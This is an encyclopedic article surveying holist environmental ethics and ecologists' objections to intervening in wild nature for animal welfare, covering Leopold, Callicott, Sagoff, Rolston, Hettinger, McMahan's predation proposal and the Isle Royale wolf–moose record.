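# Environmental ethicists and ecologists who oppose intervening in nature for animal welfare

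## The holist objection: Leopold, Callicott and Sagoff

Most wild animals die young, of predation, disease, hunger or cold. Philosophers call the pain and early death from such natural causes wild animal suffering. Some of them argue that anyone who takes animal pain seriously should try to reduce it in the wild as well as on farms, and a few, including Jeff McMahan, have asked whether people should end predation if they could. A welfare intervention is a change to wild nature meant to benefit individual animals, such as giving deer contraceptives so that fewer fawns starve. Conservation aims to protect species or habitats instead, and conservationists sometimes kill animals to do this.

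Many environmental philosophers and ecologists oppose intervening in nature for animal welfare. The philosophers object partly because they disagree with supporters of intervention about what matters morally. The case for intervening usually starts from animal liberation, a view associated with the Australian philosopher Peter Singer. It holds that the interests of all sentient animals, meaning those able to feel, deserve equal consideration. Singer's view is individualist, in that only individual beings matter morally in their own right, and a forest matters because of what it does for the creatures in it. Holists think that wholes such as species and ecosystems also matter in their own right. When a wolf kills a deer, an individualist considers the deer's painful death and the wolf's meal, while a holist considers how the herd and the forest are doing and may not regret the death at all.

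### Leopold's land ethic and Callicott's triangle

The holism in this debate comes from Aldo Leopold (1887–1948), an American forester who became a professor of game management. In *The Land Ethic* (1949), the final essay of *A Sand County Almanac*, Leopold proposed that people extend their moral community to include soils, waters, plants and animals. He called this interdependent whole the land, or the biotic community, and described man as "only a member of a biotic team". He held that an action is right if it "tends to preserve the integrity, stability, and beauty of the biotic community", and wrong if it tends the other way.

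Leopold was also a keen hunter, and published his hunting stories in the same book as his ethics. In *Animal Liberation: A Triangular Affair* (1980), J. Baird Callicott considered three explanations for how Leopold could hold his ethic and still hunt. Leopold might have been too dull to see that his ethic ruled out hunting, or he might have been a hypocrite, though hypocrites usually hide their vices. Callicott preferred to think that the land ethic and animal liberation rest on different foundations, so that killing a deer violates animal liberation but not the land ethic. Until then, the dispute had been between philosophers who gave moral standing only to human beings and those who extended it to sentient animals. Callicott added the land ethic as a third position, and thought it differed more from both than they did from each other.

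For a liberationist, the capacity to suffer is enough to give an individual moral worth. Callicott's essay instead ranks individuals by what they contribute to the good of the biotic community. Honey bees therefore have a stronger moral claim than rabbits or moles, which have richer minds but are plentiful and do nothing critical for the economy of nature. Where deer have multiplied and are wrecking a district, shooting some may be a duty. Callicott also argued that a consistent disciple of Jeremy Bentham, the utilitarian who took pain to be the basic evil, would have to regard the lynx and the cougar as murderers that torment their victims before killing them, whereas a follower of Leopold should nurture them.

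Callicott defended this ranking by analogy. Exercise is good for a person even though it strains some parts of the body and shortens the life of some cells, and a society may likewise ask its members to make sacrifices for the sake of the whole. Plato reasoned this way about the city. But the comparison with the body fails on sentience, which matters most to a liberationist, because a person feels and their cells do not, whereas a deer feels and the forest it lives in does not. Callicott granted that deriving values from ecological facts raises a logical difficulty, and appealed to a strong psychological connection between how people picture the world and what they think they owe it.

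He also applied the ranking to people. He wrote that a single deer is worth less as deer become more numerous, and that environmentalists apply the same logic to humans. He suggested that humans, as omnivores, should perhaps number about twice as many as bears. Tom Regan, the leading theorist of animal rights, replied in 1983 that a view that allows the individual to be sacrificed for the greater biotic good deserved the name "environmental fascism". Other critics estimated the human surplus that the view implied, and William Aiken put it at 90 per cent.

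Callicott, in *The land ethic*, a later handbook chapter, called that conclusion monstrous and denied that it follows. Leopold had described the stages of ethics as accretions, so the land ethic adds to the duties people already have toward family, country and humanity without cancelling any of them. Callicott offered two rules for cases where duties conflict. Duties from older and more intimate communities take precedence over those from newer and more impersonal ones, but stronger interests can reverse that order. The loggers of the American Pacific Northwest belong to the human community, which comes first. But they stand to lose jobs, for which money can compensate them, while the spotted owl faces extinction, so the owl's forest should be preserved. If saving the trees required killing the loggers, the loggers' interests would take precedence.

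This answers the problem of the bears and the worst of Regan's charge, but only by letting some individuals count for themselves after all, which leaves the question of why wild animals should not be among them. Callicott answers that duties depend on the kind of community. He argues that energy in nature passes "from stomach to stomach", that the life of one member rests on the death of another, and that one cannot assume that what is wrong between human beings is wrong between members of a biotic community. He was explaining why people may kill wild animals, but by the same reasoning they have no duty to rescue any.

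### Sagoff's argument

Mark Sagoff, a philosopher at the University of Maryland, found the same rift without relying on Callicott's theory of value. In *Animal Liberation and Environmental Ethics: Bad Marriage, Quick Divorce*, Sagoff (1984) asked what liberationists must accept if they mean what they say.

Sagoff began by distinguishing two possible grounds for duties to animals. The first is that people should not be cruel, which nobody denies and which Sagoff compared to something one learns along with tying one's shoelaces. The second is that suffering itself creates a duty in anyone able to relieve it without unreasonable sacrifice. Only this stronger principle, which Sagoff attributed to Singer, makes animal liberation philosophically interesting. But it applies to suffering whatever the cause. The philosopher D. G. Ritchie had seen the difficulty long before: whoever must save the deer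 from the hunter must also save the mouse from the cat.

The next premise is that most animal suffering happens in the wild. Sagoff used figures from Fred Hapgood's *Why Males Exist* (1979), in which a lioness might have 20 cubs in her lifetime, a mouse 1,000 young, a trout 20,000 fry and a cod a million or more. If a population stays the same size, an average of two offspring per mother survive to replace their parents, which is one in 10,000 for trout and one in ten for lions. Sagoff added that the rest typically die violently, and that a farm animal's path from birth to slaughter is often longer and less painful.

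The sum gives a number of deaths, not an amount of pain. In *Concern for Wild Animal Suffering and Environmental Ethics*, Oscar Horta (2018) concluded from similar numbers that suffering outweighs happiness in nature. Yet he allowed that some eggs perish before they contain a sentient animal, that some hatchlings are barely sentient when they die, and that a young fish may live for weeks or months before dying. His conclusion therefore depends a good deal on what very small animals can feel. But with ratios like the trout's, the total could be large even if each fry felt only a little.

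Sagoff did not spell out another consequence of this calculation. If food and space fix the number of adult trout a lake can hold, then when a fry is saved from a pike, that fry or another will die of something else. Fewer fry die only if fewer hatch. If a pair had 200 young instead of 20,000, 198 would die instead of 19,998, and the lake would hold as many adults as before.

Sagoff's remaining premise is that people could relieve some of this misery cheaply, and he supported it with a list of satirical proposals in the manner of Swift. The American government was then spending hundreds of millions of dollars to store surplus grain, and Sagoff proposed lacing it with contraceptives and leaving it out for wild animals. Officials could turn the national parks into farms, where animals would live under humane management. Families could adopt starving deer as pets. People could also feed birds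 soy protein that looks and smells like earthworms, and heat dens to keep animals from freezing. Some of these proposals are less far-fetched than others. Heating dens is unrealistic, but contraception is the only proposal that would reduce the number of births, and Singer had already suggested it as a substitute for poison in pest control.

Sagoff concluded from these premises that a liberationist must be willing, in principle, to sacrifice the authenticity, integrity and complexity of ecosystems for the sake of animals, whereas an environmentalist would sacrifice individual animals to protect those qualities. "Environmentalists cannot be animal liberationists", he wrote, nor can animal liberationists be environmentalists.

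Sagoff's paper does not argue against helping wild animals, though readers have often taken it that way. Sagoff wrote that he was not "advocating environmentalism at this time", and that it was no concern of his whether readers found the proposals absurd or inspiring. An environmentalist has to find them absurd, while a liberationist who shares Singer's utilitarianism has to take them seriously. Someone who cares more for trout than for lakes can accept every premise and decide that environmentalism must give way. A case against intervention needs the further premise that ecosystems matter more than the animals in them, which has to come from Leopold and Callicott.

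### Rights, rescue and the mountain lion

Unlike Singer, Regan did not judge actions by their consequences, and he thought a theory of rights avoided the problem. He argued that people must help animals when someone violates their rights, but that a wolf violates no rights when it kills a sheep, because it is not a moral agent and has no duties. On this view, animals have claims against people but no claim to be rescued from predators.

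Sagoff answered this defence in his paper. Following the political philosopher Henry Shue, he called a right basic if no one can enjoy any other right without it, and named two, physical security and minimum subsistence. Both are positive rights, so a government must feed the hungry where it can as well as refrain from starving its citizens. If the word "right" means the same for animals as for people, he argued, it is hypocritical to speak of animal rights while letting nearly all animals perish when one could prevent it. A rights theorist may well dispute that the word means the same for both, since deer, unlike citizens, do not belong to a state from which they can claim food.

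Jennifer Everett (2001), in *Environmental Ethics, Animal Welfarism, and the Problem of Predation*, defended animal rights but found Regan's reply too weak. A mountain lion that attacks a child does no wrong, Everett argued, yet a bystander surely must help, so the absence of injustice cannot be what excuses people from rescuing deer. Everett proposed instead that where no injustice is involved, people owe help against serious harm only to the extent that creatures of that nature ordinarily need such help to flourish. Human beings cannot flourish unless they can count on one another in emergencies. Deer flourish as deer without human protection, and might not if people always protected them.

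The rule handles the deer and the child well but has more trouble with the trout. Of each pair's 20,000 young, 19,998 do not flourish in any ordinary sense of the word, even if trout as a kind can be said to flourish without help, and a theory of individual rights is supposed to be about those individuals. Everett would have to either base his account of an animal's nature on the few that survive or accept that an early death is part of a trout's nature.

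Everett gave consequentialists a simpler reply. Consequentialism doesn't require people to intervene when doing something else would produce a better result. Stopping predators would starve or frustrate them, and their prey would then outgrow the food supply until people had to shoot the prey, so consequentialism doesn't require it. This is a sound reason to leave the mountain lion alone, but Everett concedes Sagoff's point of principle by relying on the harm that intervening would do. His reply would not apply to an intervention that did no harm.

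### Combining the two ethics

Dale Jamieson (1998), in *Animal Liberation is an Environmental Ethic*, argued that animal liberationists and environmentalists never had good reason to split. They have the same opponents, including people who clear rainforest for cattle, and animals need somewhere to live. His main argument was that creatures whose lives can go better or worse from their own point of view have primary value, while rivers and deserts have derivative value, which depends on how they fit into the lives of such creatures. Something with derivative value can still matter a great deal, and people can value it for its own sake. Jamieson noted that during the Second World War Churchill had works of art moved out of London with resources that might have saved lives, and that he may have been right to do so. On Jamieson's view, a liberationist can love a wild river the way many people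 love Venice, and fight as hard to keep it.

This shows that one person can hold both commitments without contradiction, but not what that person should do when the two conflict, which is the case at the center of Sagoff's paper. Callicott (1998), in *'Back Together Again' Again*, a reply to Jamieson, welcomed the approach but noted that Jamieson had given no way to tell when derivative value should outweigh primary value. He also observed that animal welfare is not a reliable guide to protecting habitat. Spotted owls may need old forest, while deer thrive on the shoots that come up after loggers clear it.

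Horta asked how much intervention a holist has to oppose. Environmentalists already restore wetlands and kill animals of one species to protect a plant or an ecosystem. Horta inferred that they cannot object to intervention as such, only to intervention with the wrong aim or effect. That position is consistent, since someone who culls goats to protect an island's flora is doing what Leopold's maxim recommends. But it rules out the popular argument that people should simply leave nature alone, and the remaining objection covers fewer cases. Pulling an animal out of a frozen lake does not harm the integrity of any biotic community. Vaccinating wild animals against a disease often does little harm, and several countries already do so, mainly for the benefit of people. Holists also usually place little value on the ecology of suburbs and intensively farmed land, where vast numbers of animals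 live.

Most holists let serious human interests outweigh the good of an ecosystem. Horta argued that if they give no weight at all to equally serious interests of other animals, they are favouring their own species without a reason. Callicott does have a reason, since he thinks duties grow out of particular communities, but it will persuade only people who already think that moral claims depend on membership. Horta also suggested that if what matters is that ecosystems exist, people could replace one with another that contained less suffering. He conceded that actual holists do not think like this. They value the ecosystems that exist now, and Leopold's word "integrity" is hard to reconcile with replacing them.

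### Callicott's revisions

By then Callicott's views had changed a great deal since his 1980 essay. In 1988 he published "Animal Liberation and Environmental Ethics: Back Together Again", which he called a palinode, or retraction. Its central idea, which also underlies his two rules of priority, is that people belong to several communities at once and owe different things to the members of each. He took the notion of a mixed community of humans and domestic animals from the British philosopher Mary Midgley. On this account, farm animals are parties to an old unspoken bargain in which people feed and shelter them, and protect them from wild predators, before slaughtering them painlessly for meat. Factory farming breaks this bargain. Under the revised theory, farmers have a duty to protect their sheep from wolves, but nobody has a duty to protect deer from them.

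Ten years later Callicott wrote that he repudiated "many of the conclusions" of his 1980 essay. He had become a vegetarian and favoured laws to end the eating of meat, chiefly because of what livestock do to land and water. He still held that the distinction between animal liberation and environmental ethics was real, but said he had exaggerated it for clarity. He did not retract his argument about predators. In the 1988 essay, as Jamieson pointed out, Callicott still claimed that liberationists must favour protecting "innocent vegetarian animals" from the carnivores that eat them, and he still treated this as a fault in their position.

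A more radical change came from ecology. Leopold wrote when ecologists pictured nature as tending toward a stable balance, and his maxim includes the word "stability". From the 1970s, many ecologists gave up that picture and came to see fires, storms and droughts as a normal part of how ecosystems work. The Aldo Leopold Foundation's *The Once and Future Land Ethic* describes the change as one from a "balance of nature" to a "flux of nature". If nature keeps disturbing itself, it is no longer clear what preserving its stability would mean, or why it is wrong for people to disturb it with a bulldozer.

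Callicott's solution was to judge disturbances by their scale in space and time. Tornadoes are violent but local, and droughts are extensive but infrequent, whereas industrial farming and logging are widespread and constant. Species have always gone extinct, but the present rate is far above normal. He therefore reworded Leopold's maxim to say that an action is right if the disturbance it tends to cause in the biotic community stays within "normal spatial and temporal scales", and wrong if it does not. Collomb (2017), in *J. Baird Callicott, Science, and the Unstable Foundation of Environmental Ethics*, traces this wording to Callicott's 1999 book *Beyond the Land Ethic* and criticizes the approach because an ethic that takes its norms from ecology has to change whenever ecologists change their minds.

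Callicott's new wording is in one way more lenient toward welfare interventions than the old. It might allow contraceptives in a single lake as a local disturbance, but it would not allow Sagoff's grain, spread across a continent every year. It is also less able to persuade a liberationist, who objects to losses that are normal at every scale, such as the death of 19,998 out of 20,000 young trout. A plan to end predation would still fail the test, whether or not predation is good, because Callicott counts the removal of large carnivores from across North America among the disturbances too widespread to be normal.

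## Rolston on the value of predation and wildness

Holmes Rolston III, a philosopher at Colorado State University and one of the founders of environmental ethics, went further than Callicott and held that predation was good, though not for the animal that dies. In *Disvalues in Nature*, Rolston (1992) examined the features of nature that people most often object to, including predation, parasites, waste and pain, and argued that nearly all of them help produce something valuable.

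Rolston began with critics of nature such as Darwin, who once called its workings "horribly cruel", and the biologist George Williams, who wrote that the process and products of evolution were morally unacceptable. Like Regan, Rolston held that a wolf does no wrong in killing its prey, but he thought events could still be good or bad without being right or wrong. He argued that anyone who says an animal's pain is bad even when no people are there to mind it has accepted that nature contains real disvalue, and should be ready to find real value there too. Rolston found that value mainly in the growth of life from simple beginnings to millions of species, some able to feel and think.

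### Predation and what it produced

Rolston granted that it is bad for a monkey when a tiger eats it. But he described the death as "value capture" more than a loss of value, because the tiger lives on what the monkey loses. He argued that a world of plants alone would have nobody in it to think. A world of grazing animals without hunters would have no fleet-footed deer, no fine eyesight or hearing and no advanced brains, because predators and prey evolved these by catching and escaping one another. Predation also benefits the prey species, since it limits their numbers and the survivors pass on their speed and alertness. Humans descend from hunters and would not exist without predation. "A world without bloodshed would be poorer too", he wrote. Rolston used the term "systemic value" for the value of the processes that produce living things, over and above the value of each organism.

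Rolston once wrote that the predator's pleasures match the prey's pains. This is hard to believe of many kills. Raterman (2008), in *An Environmentalist's Lament on Predation*, quotes the zoologist Hans Kruuk on four hyenas that ran down a wildebeest in the Serengeti and began eating it while it stood. It died about ten minutes after it stopped running. Rolston doubted that pleasure and pain were the right measure, and his argument depends on the abilities that predation produced being worth the suffering, rather than on pleasure balancing pain. But he offered no way to compare those abilities with the suffering.

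Ty Raterman, an environmentalist saddened by a visit to the Serengeti, accepted that predation sharpens animals' abilities and keeps their numbers in check. He denied that anyone who admires the abilities must also admire the killing. Years of addiction may leave a woman wiser and stronger than she would otherwise have been, and her friends can admire what she became while wishing she had got there another way. Some might object that a lion displays its strength while killing, whereas the woman's wisdom came later. Raterman replied that bank robbers may show courage and ingenuity during a robbery without making anyone think better of robbery.

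Raterman was replying in part to Ned Hettinger, a philosopher at the College of Charleston who has defended and revised Rolston's views. Following Rolston, Hettinger had argued that one cannot consistently value a thing and reject a process essential to what it is. He compared this to valuing the culture of the Plains tribes but not their buffalo hunts. The argument is stronger for lions than for deer. A deer would still be a deer in a country without wolves, but a lion's teeth, claws and gut all serve a life of eating other animals. Raterman admires lions and wishes they were herbivores, but a herbivorous lion would lack much of what he admires. He can still regret the killing that comes with having lions, which is all he set out to show.

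Hettinger also wrote that to oppose predation is to oppose nature. Raterman agreed but saw no harm in opposing nature, since people do so whenever they put screens on their windows. Everett denied that the principles of animal welfarists belittle nature.

In a later paper, *Animal Beauty, Ethics, and Environmental Preservation*, Hettinger (2010) counted the suffering of prey as an important disvalue but held that predation still has a "tragic beauty". That beauty may be a reason to watch a hunt without shame, but using it to justify letting hunts go on means weighing a spectator's experience against the prey's.

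Rolston's argument also doesn't show that predation has to continue now that it has produced keen eyes and quick brains. He could answer that predators maintain what they created, and that deer without wolves would slowly lose their speed. He quoted the naturalist John Muir, who found wild sheep graceful and domestic ones only half alive. The reply is fair, but it concerns change over many generations and assumes that the deer would still need their speed. Rolston did not apply this reasoning to people. He accepted that humans relax natural selection through medicine and agriculture, and he didn't think they should keep their wits sharp by bringing back the leopards that hunted their ancestors.

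Raterman himself did not want to stop predation. Like Everett, he pointed to the harm that intervening often does, and he added that regretting something does not always commit a person to preventing it. A father may think his grown son is marrying the wrong woman but say nothing out of respect for the son's autonomy, and Raterman suggested that people might respect nature's autonomy in a similar way. But a wildebeest attacked by hyenas has not chosen its situation, as the son has. If there is any autonomy to respect here, it belongs to the predator or to nature as a whole.

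### Parasites, waste and pain

Parasites are harder for Rolston to defend than lions, because they cause suffering without the speed and intelligence he admired in hunters. Some have lost the eyes, wings or brains of their ancestors. The larvae of ichneumon wasps eat caterpillars slowly from the inside. Rolston conceded that much parasitism was bad and might be "a glitch in the system". In defence of parasitism, he said that most parasites do their hosts no harm, that their life cycles are biochemically ingenious, and that those which kill their hosts tend to die out with them, so infections should become milder over time. He acknowledged some evidence against this last claim, and it could not apply to the wasp, whose larva no longer needs the caterpillar once it has finished eating. He also argued that parasites need healthy hosts, so the world must always contain more value than they take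 from it. This limits the harm parasites can do but still allows a great deal of it.

Rolston used the Salt Creek pupfish of Death Valley as an example when discussing waste in nature. A few thousand spend the winter in permanent springs. Spring runoff lets them spread downstream and multiply a hundredfold, but the streams dry up in summer and nearly all of them die. Rolston argued that little of this goes to waste, since something eats the dead fish, just as scavengers fed on the muskoxen that starved in the Canadian Arctic in the winter of 1973, when ice sealed off their food. The surplus young of one species feed the animals above them in the food chain. He admitted that some losses bring no gain, as when an elk steps on a thrush's nest, and attributed these to chance, which he thought necessary for freedom and adventure in nature. His argument accounts well for the nutrients in a stranded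 pupfish, which bacteria and insects recover, but not for anything the fish may have felt as the water ran out.

Rolston also defended pain, though he acknowledged that most sentient young starve, are killed by predators or lose their parents, and that some deer escape from wolves with terrible wounds and die slowly. He argued that pain warns animals of harm. An animal that could not feel it would not learn to avoid what injures it, and a population whose members were always in useless pain would die out or evolve to feel less of it. He concluded that natural selection "trims back" useless pain, and that the pain that remains is, on the whole, useful. He allowed for "troublesome anomalies" but thought that this had to be true statistically.

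However, selection removes a trait only if animals with the trait leave fewer descendants. Suppose a weasel already has a young vole in its jaws. Feeling no pain from then on would not help the vole leave more offspring, so selection cannot remove that pain. The same capacity for pain may save one of the vole's siblings, which escapes and breeds. Pain can therefore benefit the species even if it doesn't help most of the animals that feel it as they die.

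The Canadian philosopher Kyle Johannsen makes a related argument in *Wild Animal Ethics* (2021), drawing on Richard Dawkins. Evolution favours genes that get copied, whether or not they make their bearers happy. A male songbird spends hours singing because females like it, even though singing tires him and attracts predators. Trout have far more young than can survive, which likewise spreads the parents' genes but harms the offspring. Johannsen cites a study of meadow voles in which 88 per cent of the young died in their first month, mostly from predation. At that rate, the deaths Rolston called anomalies would be normal for young voles.

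Rolston ended the essay by claiming that the world's general character is, so far as anyone can see, the only one possible under the natural givens on Earth, and that "such a world ought also to be". He had opened by discussing the fallacy of inferring what ought to be from what is, and he thought he avoided it because his description of nature already included the value it produces. But showing that something was unavoidable shows only that nobody is to blame for it. And even if evolution could not have produced eyes and brains without bloodshed, people can do things that natural selection cannot, such as vaccinating foxes. Rolston's argument is about how the living world came to be, so it leaves open what people should do with it now.

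Rolston (2003) later put the claim more cautiously in *Naturalizing and Systematizing Evil*. He asked only whether the Earth keeps producing more diverse and complex life and whether its evils "integrate well" into that process, not whether this was the best possible world. He still held that disvalue was necessary in the search for value. This version allows that there could be better worlds than ours, and a critic may ask why people should not try to bring one about.

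### The Yellowstone cases

Rolston applied his view to decisions by the American National Park Service, whose policy is to let nature take its course. When a bison was drowning in icy water in Yellowstone, park officials ordered people to leave it alone, but some snowmobilers tried to save it anyway. Rolston sided with the officials. He also supported the park when it refused wildlife veterinarians' offer to treat bighorn sheep for pinkeye, an eye infection. The disease left many of the sheep partly blind, and they starved or fell from the slopes.

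In *Disvalues in Nature*, Rolston wrote that half the herd died. Hettinger's teaching notes on Rolston's book *Conserving Natural Value*, headed *Rolston, Chap. 4, CNV*, give 60 per cent, which agrees with the field research. Meagher, Quinn and Stackhouse (1992) estimated in *Chlamydial-caused infectious keratoconjunctivitis in bighorn sheep of Yellowstone National Park* that the disease killed about 60 per cent of some 500 sheep, roughly 300 animals, in the winter of 1981–82.

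Rolston believed that the surviving herd was "stronger now" because the sheep that lived were the ones that could resist the infection. He cited no evidence for this, and Meagher and colleagues' findings only partly support it. Limited observations the next winter suggested that half the sheep on the main winter range had caught the disease and recovered. The others may have escaped infection, in which case their survival isn't evidence of resistance. Mature rams seem to have died in disproportionate numbers, so the disease did not kill only the young and frail. By 1988 there were about 300 sheep, still well below the original number. Any resistance the herd gained was to a disease that the veterinarians had offered to treat.

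Rolston also argued that a rescue takes food from scavengers and may weaken the species by letting less capable animals breed. He thought that it violates an animal's "wild integrity" as well, so that leaving a bison to its fate respects what it is. Hettinger's notes mention a critic who asks whether non-intervention is good for the animal or only for people's idea of it as wild. It seems clear that non-intervention is not good for the drowning bison. Rolston more or less conceded this in a speech to veterinarians, published as *Ethical responsibilities toward wildlife* (1992), where he allowed that treatment would benefit the individual and denied only that it would benefit the species.

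In the same speech he said that people may intervene if they caused the suffering or threatened the species. When a truck hit a bear in Yellowstone, park staff killed it to end its pain, and Rolston approved, although a dead bear feeds scavengers whatever the cause of death. He also approved when they rescued a grizzly and her cubs from an island in Yellowstone Lake. People had made grizzlies rare there, so saving these helped to undo that interference. The exceptions fit his theory, which is about species and natural processes. They would puzzle anyone who cares about the animals for their own sake, because a broken back hurts just as much if a falling tree caused it.

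Rolston's theory does not always support leaving nature alone. He thought people might add to natural value by putting fish into the upper waters of western rivers, where a waterfall had happened to keep them out. Hettinger asks in his notes whether this undervalues wildness, and whether Rolston would also have to welcome a genetically engineered species with superior abilities. If evolution's achievements are what matter, people could in principle add to them. A firmer objection to intervening would have to rest on the value of nature's independence itself.

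### An independent nature

In *Naturalness, Wild-Animal Suffering, and Palmer on Laissez-Faire*, Hettinger (2018) offers such an objection, which he calls Respect for an Independent Nature. He defines something as natural to the extent that people have not influenced it, so a wolf is more natural than a dog. Accidental influence counts as well as deliberate control, so climate change reduces naturalness even though nobody planned it. Naturalness can return, as it has on old mining roads in the Rocky Mountains that hikers can now hardly make out.

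To show that people already value naturalness, Hettinger asks readers to imagine that Yellowstone's staff time the eruptions of the Old Faithful geyser by putting baking soda in its plumbing. Visitors would stop admiring it, though it looked the same. He then argues that this value grows as naturalness becomes scarcer. Clearing a forest was little loss when human beings were few and weak, but now that they alter the whole planet, what they have left alone is worth much more. He argues that a world in which people decided the weather, the course of every river and which species live where would be impoverished and lonely, and that a species with proper humility would not want to be in charge of everything.

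Hettinger says that the suffering of wild animals is bad in itself, whereas Rolston tries to show that it serves a purpose that redeems it. For Hettinger, this suffering gives people a reason to help, which they must weigh against the loss of naturalness. Shooting a dying elk to end its pain sacrifices little naturalness, and he thinks it would be wrong not to help when nothing significant would be lost. Eliminating predators, or giving contraceptives to whole populations, would sacrifice too much. This view avoids most of the difficulties in *Disvalues in Nature*, but it depends heavily on the weighing, and Hettinger says little about how to do it. The last wild places are worth more now that wilderness is rare, but the pain of the animals living in them is no less bad, so scarcity doesn't show that these places are worth more than relieving that pain.

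The philosopher Clare Palmer also defends leaving wild animals alone, but without appealing to naturalness. As Hettinger describes her account, people have a duty not to harm any sentient animal, but a duty to assist only those with which they are "entangled". People become entangled with an animal by breeding it to depend on them, injuring it, or benefiting from a practice that injures animals like it. A man must therefore save his drowning dog, and drivers in general owe help to a squirrel that a car has hit. Nobody owes help to a drowning wildebeest, though anyone may choose to give it.

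The two views therefore differ about what is permitted. Palmer would allow the park's veterinarians to treat the bighorns but would not require it. Hettinger's principle counts against treating them, though other reasons might outweigh it. The views also differ when people are at fault. If people introduced a disease into a herd, Palmer would have them remedy the harm, even if this meant capturing the animals and giving them implants, whereas respect for an independent nature counts against this second interference. Here Palmer is closer to Rolston, who made an exception for suffering that people cause.

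Hettinger objects that entanglement now reaches almost everywhere. Climate change, deforestation and overfishing have affected animals that never meet a person, so Palmer's rule might call for medical care and food aid for most of them. Palmer accepts that most sentient animals are now entangled with people and that her position has become more demanding. She replies that these duties are weaker than those owed to domestic animals, that it is often impossible to tell which animals climate change has harmed, and that some have benefited from it. Rolston's exception faces the same difficulty, because suffering that people had no part in becomes harder to find as they disturb more of nature.

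Johannsen thinks valuing nature is compatible with helping the animals in it, because he denies that naturalness has any value of its own. He tests this idea with pairs of cases that differ only in whether people were involved. In one pair, two islands have equally beautiful flowers, but a storm carried the seeds to the first and people planted them on the second. If naturalness were valuable in itself, the first island should be better, but Johannsen thinks the second is, if anything, because of the planters' efforts. Dying of malaria does seem worse if an enemy injected it than if a mosquito did, but he thinks this is because there is someone to blame.

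These tests are less damaging to Hettinger than they look. His claim depends on wildness being scarce on a planet where people leave their mark nearly everywhere, and a comparison of two islands leaves out that scarcity. If people had planted every island but one, many would want to keep the last as it was. The Old Faithful example is weaker, since visitors might object mainly to the deception.

Johannsen sees only indirect value in leaving nature alone. Ecosystems are complicated and people make mistakes, so an intervention may leave animals worse off. He treats this risk as a limit on when people may intervene, and compares it to surgery, which was often more dangerous than the illness until doctors understood the body better. He therefore wants research first, especially into editing the genes of wild populations. Hettinger agrees that an argument from ignorance weakens as knowledge improves,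 so he does not want to rest the case for non-intervention on it.

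## Ecologists' replies to McMahan and to welfare biology

Hettinger wanted an objection that would hold no matter how much people learned. The biologists who replied to Jeff McMahan argued more practically that an attempt to end predation would fail or would leave animals worse off than predation does.

### McMahan's argument and its condition

In *The Meat Eaters* (2010), McMahan, an American moral philosopher, asked whether people should let carnivorous species die out gradually and replace them with new plant-eating ones, or genetically alter carnivores so that their descendants ate plants, if they could do so with little sacrifice. He argued that suffering is bad for an animal whether a person or a lion causes it. People therefore have a moral reason to prevent suffering in the wild, although it is weaker than their reason not to cause suffering themselves. The main limit on intervening,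 in his view, is that people must not do more harm than they prevent.

McMahan weighed this reason against the value that many people place on species as such, but he doubted that species have this value. Biologists usually group animals into species by whether they can interbreed, and he could not see why donkeys as a group should have a special value that mules lack. He concluded that "we have reason to desire the extinction of all carnivorous species", provided that herbivores could replace them without an ecological upheaval that did more harm than ending predation would prevent.

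McMahan did not think anyone could meet this condition yet, and he said it would be unwise to try with present knowledge. He warned that herbivores, for example, could multiply, outgrow their food and die of hunger and disease, more slowly and in greater numbers than when predators killed them. He considered this one of the milder possibilities.

The philosopher Paula Casal objected to McMahan's treatment of species. She argued that islands are also hard to tell apart, since some join at low tide, and that friendships are too, but nobody infers that either has no value. This is a good answer to McMahan's point about donkeys and mules, but it doesn't show how much a species is worth when keeping it means more suffering. McMahan said in his closing reply that this was the question he cared about.

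### Camilo on evolution, Duffy on starvation

Casal was writing in the National Humanities Center's online discussion of the essay, where two biologists also took part. Gerardo Camilo, a professor of biology at Saint Louis University, argued that a world of herbivores would not last. He used the idea of an evolutionarily stable strategy, from the British biologist John Maynard Smith, who applied game theory to evolution. Here, a strategy is a set of rules that an animal follows, such as "eat only plants". It is evolutionarily stable if no rare alternative can spread once the whole population follows it.

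The usual test of whether a strategy is stable compares numbers of offspring. W(A, B) is the expected number of offspring of an animal that follows strategy A among animals that follow B. Herbivory, H, is stable against meat-eating, M, if W(H, H) is greater than W(M, H), or if the two are equal and W(H, M) is greater than W(M, M). In other words, a lone meat-eater among herbivores must have fewer offspring on average than they do. If it has equally many, a meat-eater among meat-eaters must have fewer than a herbivore would among them.

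Camilo argued that herbivory would fail this test in a bad year. Food runs short, and because there are no predators, there are many carcasses. Most of the hungry herbivores ignore them and starve, but one eats some meat and survives until the plants grow back. Digesting it would not be hard, since many herbivores already get a good deal of protein from seeds and nuts. If the animal's descendants inherit the habit, they will do better in each famine, and the habit will spread. An animal that went on to hunt would then have abundant prey, no competitors and no enemies. Camilo concluded that, given enough time, "we will be back where we started".

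A commenter using the name Closet Puritan made a similar argument about birth control. If people altered deer so that each doe had only two fawns in her life, any mutation that let a doe have more would spread quickly, because her descendants would soon outnumber the rest.

McMahan replied that anyone able to remove predators without disaster would also be able to keep them from coming back. Whether a strategy is stable depends on the environment, so whoever controls the environment can decide which strategies are stable. People could alter genes again when a new predator or an unusually fertile deer appeared, or grow more food for the herbivores. He conceded that this might be fanciful but saw no reason in principle why it had to be.

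This is a fair answer to a claim of impossibility, but it changes the proposal. The original essay described a finite transition, after which lions would eat plants. The reply describes supervision that must continue for as long as there are animals, which is a much greater loss for someone who values wildness. Camilo's argument is also weaker than it looks, even without McMahan's answer. A deer that scavenges is still very different from a wolf, and if new hunters took a hundred thousand years to evolve, prey would live without them for that long. Whether that would be better for the prey depends on how they would die in the meantime.

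Pat Duffy, who wrote as a biologist, gave the example of Isle Royale, an island national park in Lake Superior. Moose reached it before wolves did, stripped the vegetation and starved in large numbers. Duffy wrote that both populations had been fairly stable since the wolves came, and that predators steady prey numbers in many other places. Duffy also pointed out that most animals are insects and other invertebrates, and that without insect predators there would be far more crop-eating insects. Someone who wants all carnivorous species gone has to include ladybirds and spiders, which McMahan's closing reply does not mention.

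Duffy remarked that "human value systems" should not be applied to systems people do not fully understand. Duffy had praised the decision to let a great fire burn in Yellowstone, because fresh growth afterwards revived the elk. McMahan observed that this praise is also a value judgment, and that it leaves out the thousands of animals that burned to death.

### The Isle Royale record

Researchers have counted the wolves and moose of Isle Royale since 1958, in the longest-running study of a predator and its prey, so Duffy's claim can be checked. The island's early history supports the claim. Moose arrived around 1905, and by 1930 the biologist Adolph Murie estimated their number at 1,000 to 3,000. According to the National Park Service's *The Wolves of Isle Royale*, Murie found nearly all their winter food plants overbrowsed and predicted a die-off, which began in 1933. A pathologist examined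 24 carcasses and found "little but malnutrition as the cause of death", and by 1936 only 400 to 500 moose remained.

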